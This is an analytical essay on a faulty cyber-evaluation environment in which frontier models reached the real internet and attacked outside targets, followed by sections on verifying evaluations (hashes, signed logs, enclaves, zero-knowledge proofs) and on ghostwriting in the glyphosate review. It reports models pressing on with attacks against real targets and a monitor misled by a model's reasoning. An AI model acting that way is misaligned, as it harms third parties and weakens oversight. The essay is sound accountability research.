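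An evaluator can publish such details quickly. UK AISI detected unsanctioned activity in a separate test on 28 July and by 4 August had published a report giving the models' names, the number of events and the times of detection. It identified 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so its case differs from Irregular's. It also risked less by disclosing these details, since it does not depend on developers' fees.

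### Which scores came from the affected environments

In their statements, none of the companies identifies a published score that came from an affected environment. Anthropic's incidents all occurred in cyber evaluations that it regularly runs before a release, and involved an early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. A reader could therefore start with the system cards for the three released models, but would not know which results to doubt. In a single post, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol in its account of AISI's test but did not name the models that Irregular had tested. Irregular describes the affected test set only as one of its most sophisticated.

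None of the developers corrects a published result in its statements about the incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular also do not say that the published scores still stand, which would at least indicate that someone had checked. Whether a developer should withdraw an affected score depends partly on how much the fault changed it, and outsiders do not have the figures to work that out.

The low rate of break-ins is little help in judging the scores. Irregular puts it at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's July figures give about 1 in 23,500 runs, though they include many tests besides Irregular's. Judging the scores requires knowing how many runs had a connection that the model could use. Suppose a model completed one scenario 50 times on a connected machine, downloaded a helpful tool in 20 of those runs, and never attacked an outsider. The incident count would be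 zero, but 40% of the runs would have had help that the published description ruled out.

The dispute over whether only one scenario was affected also bears on how far overall success rates could be wrong. One faulty challenge can change a suite's overall success rate by at most 100/*n* percentage points, where *n* is the number of equally weighted challenges. In a suite of 226 challenges, the size of Irregular's FrontierCyber, that is less than half a point. If 50 of the 226 were faulty, the error could be as large as 22 points. Irregular's account implies that the effect on any average was probably trivial. Anthropic's account allows for a larger error, because it shows that the open connection extended to at least three scenarios.

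### What open internet access does to a score

A model with internet access can look up documentation for unfamiliar software, download tools, or find a published solution to a similar problem. AISI gave its models internet access so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. Irregular also argues that scenarios are less realistic without it. In a test labelled offline, this help would make the score overstate what the model can do without the internet. The score might still be a better measure of the danger, since criminals also have internet access.

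The internet connection could also lower a score by taking up time that a model could have spent on the intended target. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 recorded actions and spent most of the session on outside services. The session timed out while the model was preparing another attempt. Anthropic's internal model scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets.

In two of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, the model had difficulty reaching the intended target or could not reach it at all. If a fault made the target unreachable, even the most capable attacker would have failed. A developer that recorded such a run as a failure would underestimate the model's capabilities, which is more dangerous than overestimating them when the result informs a decision to release the model.

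The accuracy of the scores could also depend on how the evaluator graded the runs. A grader that checks only for the hidden text would give no credit for breaking into the wrong company, but one that awards points for stages, such as gathering information and extracting data, might credit a run for work against a real victim. The post-mortem does not describe the grading. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure whether the route Mythos 5 chose was an intended solution to the challenge. Irregular may have had good reason to keep its solutions private, but a developer that does not know what counts as a solution cannot easily judge whether the score is right.

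The break-ins are weak evidence of the models' hacking skill. Irregular says that the real domain lacked common protections and that most frontier models could easily exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI also describe the weaknesses as basic. The break-ins do not fit the description given by Andrew Schoka, chief executive of the security start-up Hardshell, who told the New York Times that the hacks by AI models were of a kind normally attributed to state-backed groups with months to plan. His description may fit the Hugging Face attack, which exploited a previously unknown vulnerability.

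In most of the affected runs, the misconfiguration most likely had no effect on the score or raised it modestly, because a model that believes it is offline has little reason to look for a connection. In the few runs that ended in a break-in, it most likely lowered the score. Comparisons between a new model and a baseline should be more reliable than either score alone if both models worked in the same environment and were about equally likely to discover the connection. The second condition is doubtful, since more capable models are probably better at finding the connection.

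A developer that still has the model version could replace these guesses with a measurement by rerunning the same scenarios with the connection closed and the target working. It could then publish both scores. Given Irregular's usual turnaround, the runs themselves might take only two or three days.

### What a model's belief in a simulation shows

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the fault lay mainly with the set-up and not with the models' aims. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and it repeatedly referred to one in its written reasoning. In September Anthropic retreated from this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

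The change came from experiments on the transcripts, in which Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output from each step of its run, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified such signs in its reasoning after only about 1% of its actions. Apparently, it could recognize the evidence but read it differently once it had a task to finish.

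Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its harmful plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting on a belief that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious.

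When told bluntly that the target was live on the public internet, the model did not carry out the plan by its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Its belief that the target was not live may therefore have had some effect, but the model needed much less evidence to keep that belief than to give it up.

The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model stopped when it realized its target was real, which Anthropic had cited in July as an encouraging sign, but it carried on in most replays. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents. That is also encouraging, but three stops out of three are compatible with a true stopping rate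 as low as 29% (the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval).

A separate case makes the belief look like even less of an excuse. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, by Kumari, describes the October findings of AISI and Anthropic on the test that AISI ran in July. Mythos 5 continued its attack even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. In replays from one point in that run, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

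Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in the four incidents from Irregular's tests, and no attempt to conceal what the models had done. The experiments suggest instead that the models were willing to risk harm to finish a task and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. Constantin distinguished between four laboratories losing control of their models, which would be a matter of capability, and one badly configured environment, which is a matter of managing a supplier. Anthropic's September analysis suggests that its own incidents involved both a fault on the supplier's part and a fault in the models.

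Evaluators already discount good behaviour from a model that suspects it is in a test, as Apollo Research did with GPT-6 Astra. If developers also discount bad behaviour whenever the model claims to be in a simulation, almost nothing a model does in a test will count as evidence about its intentions. Experiments that change the evidence the model sees and record its actions avoid this problem, because they do not depend on the model's own account.

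That account can mislead automated checks as well. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about half when it could not.

Anthropic did this analysis on its own models, using AI graders for much of it. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. Its November report on how Anthropic uses AI in research is separate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

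### One evaluator, four developers

Similar results from four competing developers may not be independent evidence if one firm built all the test environments, because the environments could share the same mistake.

Suppose each environment has a 10% chance of a serious fault. If four developers use separate environments, the chance that all four results are faulty is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and the chance that at least one is faulty is 34%. If they share one environment, both chances are 10%. Sharing makes faults rarer, but when one occurs it affects every developer, and nobody has an unaffected result that could reveal the fault by comparison.

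Averaging the results does not remove an error they share. Suppose each score contains an error from the shared environment and another specific to the test of that model, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single score then has an error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. The average of four scores has an error of √(10² + 10²/4), or about 11 points, while four tests in separate environments would reduce it to about 7. Adding more developers who use the same environment cannot reduce the error below 10 points.

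Sharing an evaluator makes models easier to compare. If the test environment makes every model look five points better than it is, the error disappears when one score is subtracted from another. If four developers used four different evaluators, they would have trouble telling differences between models from differences between tests. A shared evaluator is therefore reasonable for ranking models but risky for deciding whether any of them is safe, since the error remains in each individual score. It can also warn developers quickly, as Irregular did once Anthropic had alerted it.

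A second evaluator might have caught the problem, but only if it had used its own test environment. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The result is preliminary and METR was checking its own work, but it suggests that not all evaluators had the same fault. A government institute that reused Irregular's scenarios could reproduce their faults, no matter how independent its staff and funding were.

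Readers should therefore judge how well results support each other by the number of separate test environments rather than the number of developers. This is difficult when system cards don't name the tester, because four developers could each credit an "external partner" without readers realizing it was the same firm.

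## Evidence that a run took place as reported

Outsiders cannot work out which published scores came from Irregular's faulty environments, because neither the firm nor its clients have released the records of the runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Someone who trusted neither the developer nor the evaluator would need at least six records to confirm that a run took place as reported.

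| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model identifier, ideally a fingerprint of the weights (the numbers that make up the model) | The tested model may not be the released one |
| Version of the test code and environment | The evaluator may have changed tasks or grading between models |
| Settings, including budget, tools and safeguards | A small budget can make a capable model look weak |
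| Complete logs | A leaked answer can pass for skill |
| List of discarded runs, with reasons | Three successes in 14 runs can become three in 10 |
| Scoring decision for each run | Nobody can recount the disputed cases |

Evaluation logs are easier to check when they share a format, because one program can read logs from many evaluators. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, comes closest to a common standard, and METR also uses it. Inspect saves a file for each evaluation with the task, the model's name, the settings, the messages and the scores. But an evaluator could delete a file with an unwelcome result and publish the one from the next run, and nothing prevents someone from editing a file afterwards.

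### The tested model and the released model

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. Its announcement cited a score of 1417, which put Maverick second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to what Meta called an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to voters. It also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable model to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd.

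The votes may all have been genuine and the score correct for the version tested, but it was a mistake to treat it as the released model's score. Because that model's weights were public, anyone could have caught the mismatch if LMArena had published a fingerprint of the tested weights. Customers of a closed model have no weights to compare, so they need another way to learn which model is answering them.

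A provider can also switch models to save money. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how a provider might serve a smaller model, a compressed copy of the advertised model, or a mixture of answers from the advertised model and a cheaper one. In "benchmark evasion", the provider recognizes likely test questions and sends only those to the advertised model. The evaluator then gets an accurate score for a model that ordinary customers rarely use.

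Evaluators cannot reliably detect a substituted model by reading its answers. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish each of four models from a compressed copy of itself. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing, although an earlier study distinguished entirely different models about 98% of the time. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either, since a hidden instruction can make it give another name.

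Statistical tests can be better at detecting cruder substitutions, but they need answers from the genuine model for comparison. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), for example, builds a fingerprint of each claimed model from a reference service and compares the suspect service with it. For an unreleased or closed model, the only reference may be the developer's own service.

### Publishing a hash before the test

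A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

An evaluator can use a cryptographic hash to commit itself to a plan without revealing it. It writes down the tasks, the number of runs, the budget, the scoring rules and the reasons for which it may discard a run. It adds random characters so that nobody can confirm a guess at the plan, hashes the whole text, and publishes the hash somewhere with a reliable date. After the test, it publishes the plan and the random characters, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that they match the original commitment.

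A match proves that the plan existed by that date and that nobody has changed it since. If the plan specified fourteen runs and counted runs with a faulty environment as failures, the evaluator could not drop four faulty runs and report three successes out of ten without visibly departing from the plan.

The same method works for questions that must stay secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) suggests sharing the hash of a private benchmark, so that a developer can claim progress on a fixed set of questions without releasing them. But a hash does not show who has read a file, so publishing a hash of the FrontierMath problems would not have revealed OpenAI's access to them.

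Publishing a hash of a test plan does not prove that the test took place. An evaluator could also publish hashes of five different plans and later reveal only the one that suited the result, which is a form of selective publication. A public register that lists every hash under the evaluator's name would at least show readers that there were five.

Hashing takes negligible computing time, since a laptop can hash a gigabyte in a few seconds. The main burden is that the evaluator has to decide its rules before it sees the results. Tests of new models often go wrong in unexpected ways, so even a good plan will sometimes need changes. The evaluator can add a dated amendment with its own hash, so that readers can judge whether the change was reasonable.

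### Signed logs that only grow

A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular secret key approved a file. An append-only log combines signatures with hashes. The evaluator adds an entry for each event, and each entry's hash depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Altering or deleting an old entry in a hash-chained log changes every later hash. The evaluator regularly sends the latest hash to outside witnesses, who keep copies. If the evaluator later rewrites the log, its hashes will no longer match the witnesses' copies. Web browsers already depend on public logs of this kind to detect fraudulent website certificates.

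Readers can check that a run belongs to the log without seeing the whole log if the evaluator arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. The evaluator hashes the records in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, until a single "root" remains. For a log of 141,006 runs, the tree has 18 levels, so someone who holds the root can use 18 further hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte, to confirm that a given run belongs to the log. The evaluator can keep the other runs private if they contain dangerous material.

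A signed log proves that its contents have not changed since the witnesses received the hash, but not that they were true to begin with. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a provider's signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. An evaluator can also leave a run out of the log.

Two practices make missing runs easier to detect. The evaluator can log the start of each run before its outcome is known, so that a dropped run leaves a start with no recorded end. The developer can sign its own record of usage, which can then be compared with the evaluator's log. If each run uses about 2 million tokens and the log contains ten runs, but the developer's servers recorded 28 million tokens, about four runs are missing. This comparison fails if the two parties agree to hide the same runs, which is a real possibility when both would benefit from the same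 result.

Again, committing to a log by hashing it takes little computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a time of 5.8 milliseconds for committing to the entire record of a language model's calculation, which is far more detailed than a normal evaluation log. Storage and confidentiality are larger burdens, since the logs of long agent runs can be enormous and may describe real vulnerabilities.

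### Running the test in secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, often called an enclave, with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip contains a secret key and uses it to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. The signed statement is an attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an evaluation around this feature:

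1. The enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key and attests to both.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the attestation. The developer then sends its model in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends its test code and questions. Neither sees the other's material.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces one aggregate result.
4. The enclave signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.

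A customer can later use a model running in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash differs from that of the tested model and attaches an attestation to every reply. This would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4 Maverick, since the experimental version's score could not have carried over to a model with a different hash.

Schnabl and colleagues measured the prototype's cost on ordinary processors by running Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. They report that it cost 2.2 times as much as the same work outside an enclave and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. In their price table, however, processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one and $0.12 on a GPU, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The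 factor of 21.7 instead compares the ordinary processor without an enclave to the GPU. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU.

The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed it. On a standard multiple-choice test, the compressed version scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. Their design can attest that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but this does not show that the two would score the same.

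Newer GPUs have secure modes of their own, which remove most of the slowdown under good conditions:

| Source | Hardware and workload | Reported cost of the secure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* | Nvidia Hopper, typical queries | Below 7% |
| Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* | One Nvidia H100, repeatedly swapping models in and out | 45–70% more throughput without it |
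| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Nvidia B200 | 1–3% if well configured, 30–40% with stock software |

The low figures come mostly from people at companies with a commercial interest in the technology. But the figures also differ because the secure mode adds work mainly when data moves on or off the GPU. An evaluation that keeps one model loaded should come closer to the low figures.

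Attestation still requires trust in the hardware maker. Song lists three weak points: the maker's master keys, its built-in software, and leaks through side channels such as timing or memory patterns. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several makers. Readers could then rely on whichever maker they trust, but the secret model would be exposed if any one of the systems failed.

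The three benchmarks were also much simpler than the hacking tests in Irregular's simulated networks. An evaluator running those tests would need to attest to the model, every machine in the network, and the connections between the machines.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows, without revealing the secret inputs, that a calculation produced a given output. For a language model, the secret input is usually the weights. The evidence is mathematical, so unlike attestation, it does not depend on a chip maker.

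South and colleagues applied cryptographic proofs to evaluations in 2024. They first translated the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints. For each test question, the developer then generated a proof that a model whose weights matched a published hash gave a particular answer. Anyone could check the proofs, compare the answers with the correct ones and recalculate the score. The developer could later show that a customer was using the same model by proving the customer's answer against the same hash. South and colleagues proposed delivering the answer at once and the proof later, or generating a proof only when somebody challenged an answer.

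The largest language model tested had only 250,000 parameters. Proving one step of its output took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte key. A language model needs one step per token, so proving a 1,000-token answer one step at a time would have taken about 32 days.

Proofs have since become much faster. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's speed as about 110 tokens per second on one GPU. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents another fast system.

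| System | Model | Length proved | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One step | 2,781 s | 2.7 s |
| zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | One inference | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s per request, in batches | 17 s |
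| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s |

The results in the table come from different hardware, so they are only a rough guide to progress. Much of the gain depends on software written for GPUs. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens of GPT-2, a model from 2019, took 104 to 526 seconds on ordinary processors. Model size is now less of an obstacle. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a model 104 times larger took only 8.3 times as long to prove.

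Proving a run still takes much more computing time than running the model normally. FlashProve used about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as a standard system processing the same text, and Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software. Solberg estimates that a proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, which is affordable for a short question-and-answer test.

Generating proofs for a test with 100 agent runs of a million tokens each would take one GPU more than ten days at FlashProve's reported speed. FlashProve also cannot yet handle runs this long, because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Sable's longest published proof covers 16,384 tokens.

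The proofs also apply to an altered copy of the model. Ordinary models use rounded decimal numbers, and their results can vary slightly with the hardware and the order of operations. FlashProve and Sable replace these models with exact whole-number versions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from the ordinary Llama model matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. Solberg found agreement at 86.3% of positions for Qwen2.5-32B. A developer could make the proof apply to the product itself by serving customers the whole-number version, at some loss of accuracy.

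Song proposes checking the model in its normal form by proving random samples of the calculation. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the calculation, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song has produced proofs mainly for small models, so the amount of work needed for a frontier model is uncertain.

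Each system has limitations. In its main benchmark, FlashProve verified one generated token per request, though it has an option to check the whole reply under a looser rule. Solberg, who built a competing system, adds that a reply someone had cut short would pass as a complete one. Sable checks the whole reply, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

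### How many runs to check

Hashes and proofs can preserve the records of faulty runs as well as those of sound ones, so somebody still has to check for faults. Reading every log takes a lot of work, and a random sample is often enough. If 2% of an evaluator's runs are faulty, the chance that 150 randomly chosen runs are all sound is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so checking 150 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. The total number of runs hardly affects this result, provided it is much larger than 150.

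Rare faults are much harder to find. If a checker had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search at random, the chance of including at least one of the six break-ins would have been

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six runs, the checker would have to examine a fraction *f* of all runs such that (1 − *f*)⁶ = 0.05. That gives *f* = 39%, or about 55,000 runs. Even then, the chance of finding all six would be only about 0.4% (0.39⁶), so most of the affected organizations might never have heard about the break-ins.

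Checking a random sample of runs is enough to find out whether a score is roughly right. If 150 sampled runs are all sound, a reader can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all runs are faulty. Faults that rare cannot change the overall success rate by more than about two percentage points. This assumes that the checker recognizes every fault. If 2% of runs are faulty, a checker who notices only half of the faults has about a 78% chance of finding one in 150 runs, and would need to read about 300 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

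When even one event matters, such as a break-in at a real company, someone has to screen every log. In practice, a program or an AI model screens the logs first and people read what it flags. This screening can fail, as Anthropic found when its first search missed a set of transcripts. An evaluator can estimate how often screening misses a break-in by planting, say, 100 artificial ones among the logs and counting how many it catches.

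Looking for the cause of an incident instead of the incident itself also helps. The break-ins were extremely rare, but the internet connection that allowed them may have been open in thousands of runs. If it was open in 2% of all runs, checking the network settings in 150 random runs would probably have found it. If every run of a scenario used the same settings, checking one run from each scenario would have been even better.

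The parties under scrutiny should not choose which runs are checked. The evaluator can publish the root hash of its complete log, then select the runs using a number that nobody controls, such as the next public lottery draw. If the evaluator later altered or removed a selected run, the log's root hash would no longer match the published one.

### Genuine records of bad tests

South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If Irregular had run its scenarios in secure hardware, the chips would have signed a hash of the faulty configuration. The attestation would have been valid even though the machines were connected to the internet. A reader could have detected the fault only by comparing the configuration with the description of the test.

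Other defects would also go undetected. The task may be impossible, the budget too small, or the answers already in the model's training data. The model may also behave well because it recognizes the test, and a zero-knowledge proof could confirm every token of its reply without showing how it would behave elsewhere. Such a proof covers only the model's own calculation. If a broken tool falsely reports that an attack has succeeded, the proof confirms only that the model received this message and responded to it. Song explicitly states that his system does not guarantee that tool outputs are true.

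Secrecy makes bad tests harder to notice. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the public may see only hashes of the test and one aggregate result. This protects the questions from leaking, but with only these, a reader cannot tell a demanding test of hacking ability from a trivial quiz. To judge the test, someone outside the two companies has to read the questions and a sample of the logs, under whatever rules govern access to them.

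Publishing a hash of an agreed specification before the first run takes the least work of these techniques, and it would have helped most in Irregular's case. If Anthropic and Irregular had done this, they could now release the specification and show which of them had departed from it.

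## Who is the author of a commissioned evaluation

A digital signature on a log does not show who designed the test, who wrote the conclusions, or who will investigate if somebody finds a mistake. Readers of scientific papers look to the author list for this information. Authorship gives a person both credit and accountability for the work, but sponsored research can separate the two. In ghostwriting, a sponsor's employees write a text that outside scientists sign, so the scientists get the credit and the employees, who know the text best, are not accountable for it.

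### The rules for naming authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of editors whose rules most medical journals follow, sets four conditions. An author must meet all of them:

1. Contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. Draft the text, or review it critically for important intellectual content.
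3. Approve the final version.
4. Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved.

ICMJE added the accountability condition in 2013. An author can meet it without having done every part of the work. A statistician cannot repeat a surgeon's operations, for example, but she should know which colleague performed them and help find out what went wrong if a problem arises. ICMJE also wants everyone who made a substantial contribution to have the chance to review and approve the draft, so a lead writer can't deny someone authorship by withholding the manuscript.

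People who helped in smaller ways belong in the acknowledgements. Raising money, general supervision and polishing the language do not make someone an author. ICMJE advises authors to say what each of these people did and to get their written permission, since readers may take an acknowledgement as an endorsement. A contribution statement lists who did what, often using CRediT, a standard set of 14 roles that separates writing the first draft from editing it. The statement can include both authors and non-authors, but being listed does not make someone accountable for the paper.

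Under ICMJE's separate rules on sponsors, authors should state what part the sponsor played in designing the study, in collecting, analysing and interpreting the data, and in writing the report, and whether it could restrict publication. If the sponsor played no part, authors should say so. Authors should also avoid contracts that limit their access to the data or their freedom to publish.

The Good Publication Practice guidelines adapt these rules to the drug industry. Specialists in medical publishing wrote the guidelines for company-sponsored research and revised them in 2022. The sponsor and authors should agree in writing on their roles before they start drafting. Company employees may be authors if they meet the ICMJE conditions, and a professional writer may help if the paper names the writer and whoever paid for the help. A company may therefore write much of a paper as long as it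 discloses that it did.

AI researchers work under looser rules, and neither arXiv nor NeurIPS defines authorship as closely as ICMJE does. Many researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free repository that does not check who contributed what. It holds everyone who signs a paper responsible for the whole paper and does not accept AI tools as authors. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, also held authors responsible for all their content under its 2025 rules, and asked them to describe any use of a language model that was an important or unusual part of their method. It also requires accepted papers to disclose funding and competing interests.

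### The glyphosate review

The long dispute over Monsanto's weed killer Roundup shows what can happen when readers are wrong about who wrote a paper. In April 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, an Elsevier journal, published a review of the safety of glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient. The review concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people under present and expected conditions of use. It listed three authors, none of whom worked for Monsanto: Gary Williams of New York Medical College, Robert Kroes of the University of Utrecht, and Ian Munro of Cantox, a Canadian firm.

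The authors did acknowledge the company. According to Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), they thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" and "key personnel" there for scientific support. The passages that Bayer, Monsanto's present owner, quotes in its defence mention exposure assessments and discussions, but not writing.

Two internal emails suggest that Monsanto employees helped write the paper by Williams, Kroes and Munro. The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes an email of 25 May 2000 in which Lisa Drake, who worked on government affairs, praised seven employees for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building with the papers' authors". In 2015 another employee, William Heydens, proposed a new paper that Monsanto would write and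 outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the Williams, Kroes and Munro paper that way.

Drake wrote within weeks of publication and had no obvious reason to invent the work she was praising, though she was also describing a companion paper on environmental effects. Heydens wrote fifteen years later, in loose language. Together the emails are strong evidence that employees wrote some of the review, but much weaker evidence of how much they wrote. The emails also do not show what the listed authors changed.

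The emails became public in 2017, during a lawsuit over cancer. New York Medical College looked into this and said it found "no evidence" that Williams had broken its policy against signing ghostwritten papers. In 2018, three other glyphosate papers with Williams as an author received an expression of concern and long corrections, because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or its involvement. The 2000 review was left unchanged, and according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), researchers and officials kept citing it without criticism.

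Alexander Kaurov, of Victoria University of Wellington, and the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes had traced those citations. On 25 July 2025 they asked the journal to retract the review. Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, said nobody had brought him a complaint before. He finished his investigation in a month, and the retraction appeared in late November.

Van den Berg retracted the article mainly because Monsanto employees had apparently co-written it without being named as authors. He also objected that its conclusions about cancer were based only on unpublished Monsanto studies. *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, also mentions possible undisclosed payments to the authors. Kroes and Munro were dead, and Williams did not reply to van den Berg's questions.

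Van den Berg stressed that he took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. He did not need one to retract the article, because Elsevier's *Article Correction, Retraction and Removal Policy* allows an editor to do so after a breach of publishing policy that destroys confidence in the article's integrity. In a statement carried by IFLScience, Bayer replied that Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the listed authors had full control of the manuscript.

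### The call to reverse the retraction

In July 2026, 66 researchers asked for the paper's reinstatement. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, point out that van den Berg identified no fraud and, in their view, no scientific flaw. They write that the missing cancer studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not have shared them, and that the original authors had disclosed the gap. The New Lede describes some of the omitted research as published, which would weaken this defence. Later reviewers who had access to all the studies reached similar conclusions. Borgert and colleagues also complain that van den Berg apparently did not contact the Monsanto scientists thanked by name in the paper, or the estates of the dead authors.

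That last complaint is fair, because the Monsanto scientists could have explained who drafted what, and the editor could easily have asked them. The objection that he acted eight years late is weaker, because a delay doesn't weaken the evidence, though it leaves fewer people to answer it. If Borgert and colleagues mean the public record when they say he had nothing to go on beyond emails from 2015, they are wrong, because that record includes Drake's email from 2000.

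Some of the later work they cite is also less independent than it looks. One supporting paper, from 2015, has Helmut Greim, one of the 66, as first author and openly lists a Monsanto employee as a coauthor. Another, a 2016 report by four expert panels, has Williams himself as first author, and the publisher issued an erratum to it in 2018. Regulators' assessments are better support, since regulators could examine the underlying studies themselves.

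Both camps have interests to declare. Kaurov and Oreskes received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which Borgert and colleagues link to litigation against industry. Jason MacLean, who joined them in later retraction requests, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. Ten of the 66 disclose relevant jobs, consulting or legal work in the past five years, but are identified only by their initials. One is "AF", which could be Anne Fairbrother or Allan Felsot, so readers cannot tell which of them has the interest.

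The editorial on false authorship, signed by 66 people, wrongly credited the Retraction Watch article to "M. Mozart", apparently because Mike Mozart took the photograph at the top of the page. Borgert sent in a correction on the day the editorial appeared, and the journal published it thirteen days later as *Corrigendum* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026). He asked the journal to delete the reference because its details were wrong and other press reports covered the same ground, but he did not explain how the error arose. The error does not affect the editorial's argument.

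Van den Berg has refused to reverse the retraction. The publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating Greim's 2015 paper and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Mother Jones' *The EPA relied on an influential glyphosate study* (2026) describes a memo in which an investigator at the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that a Monsanto employee was a ghostwriter on the 2013 paper. The agency still cited that paper in 2020. Kirkland denies the charge and points to a sentence in the paper stating that he and Kier are solely responsible for its writing and content. Readers can use such a sentence to learn whom to ask about errors, but not to settle who wrote the text when the sentence itself is disputed.

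### What each side takes authorship to establish

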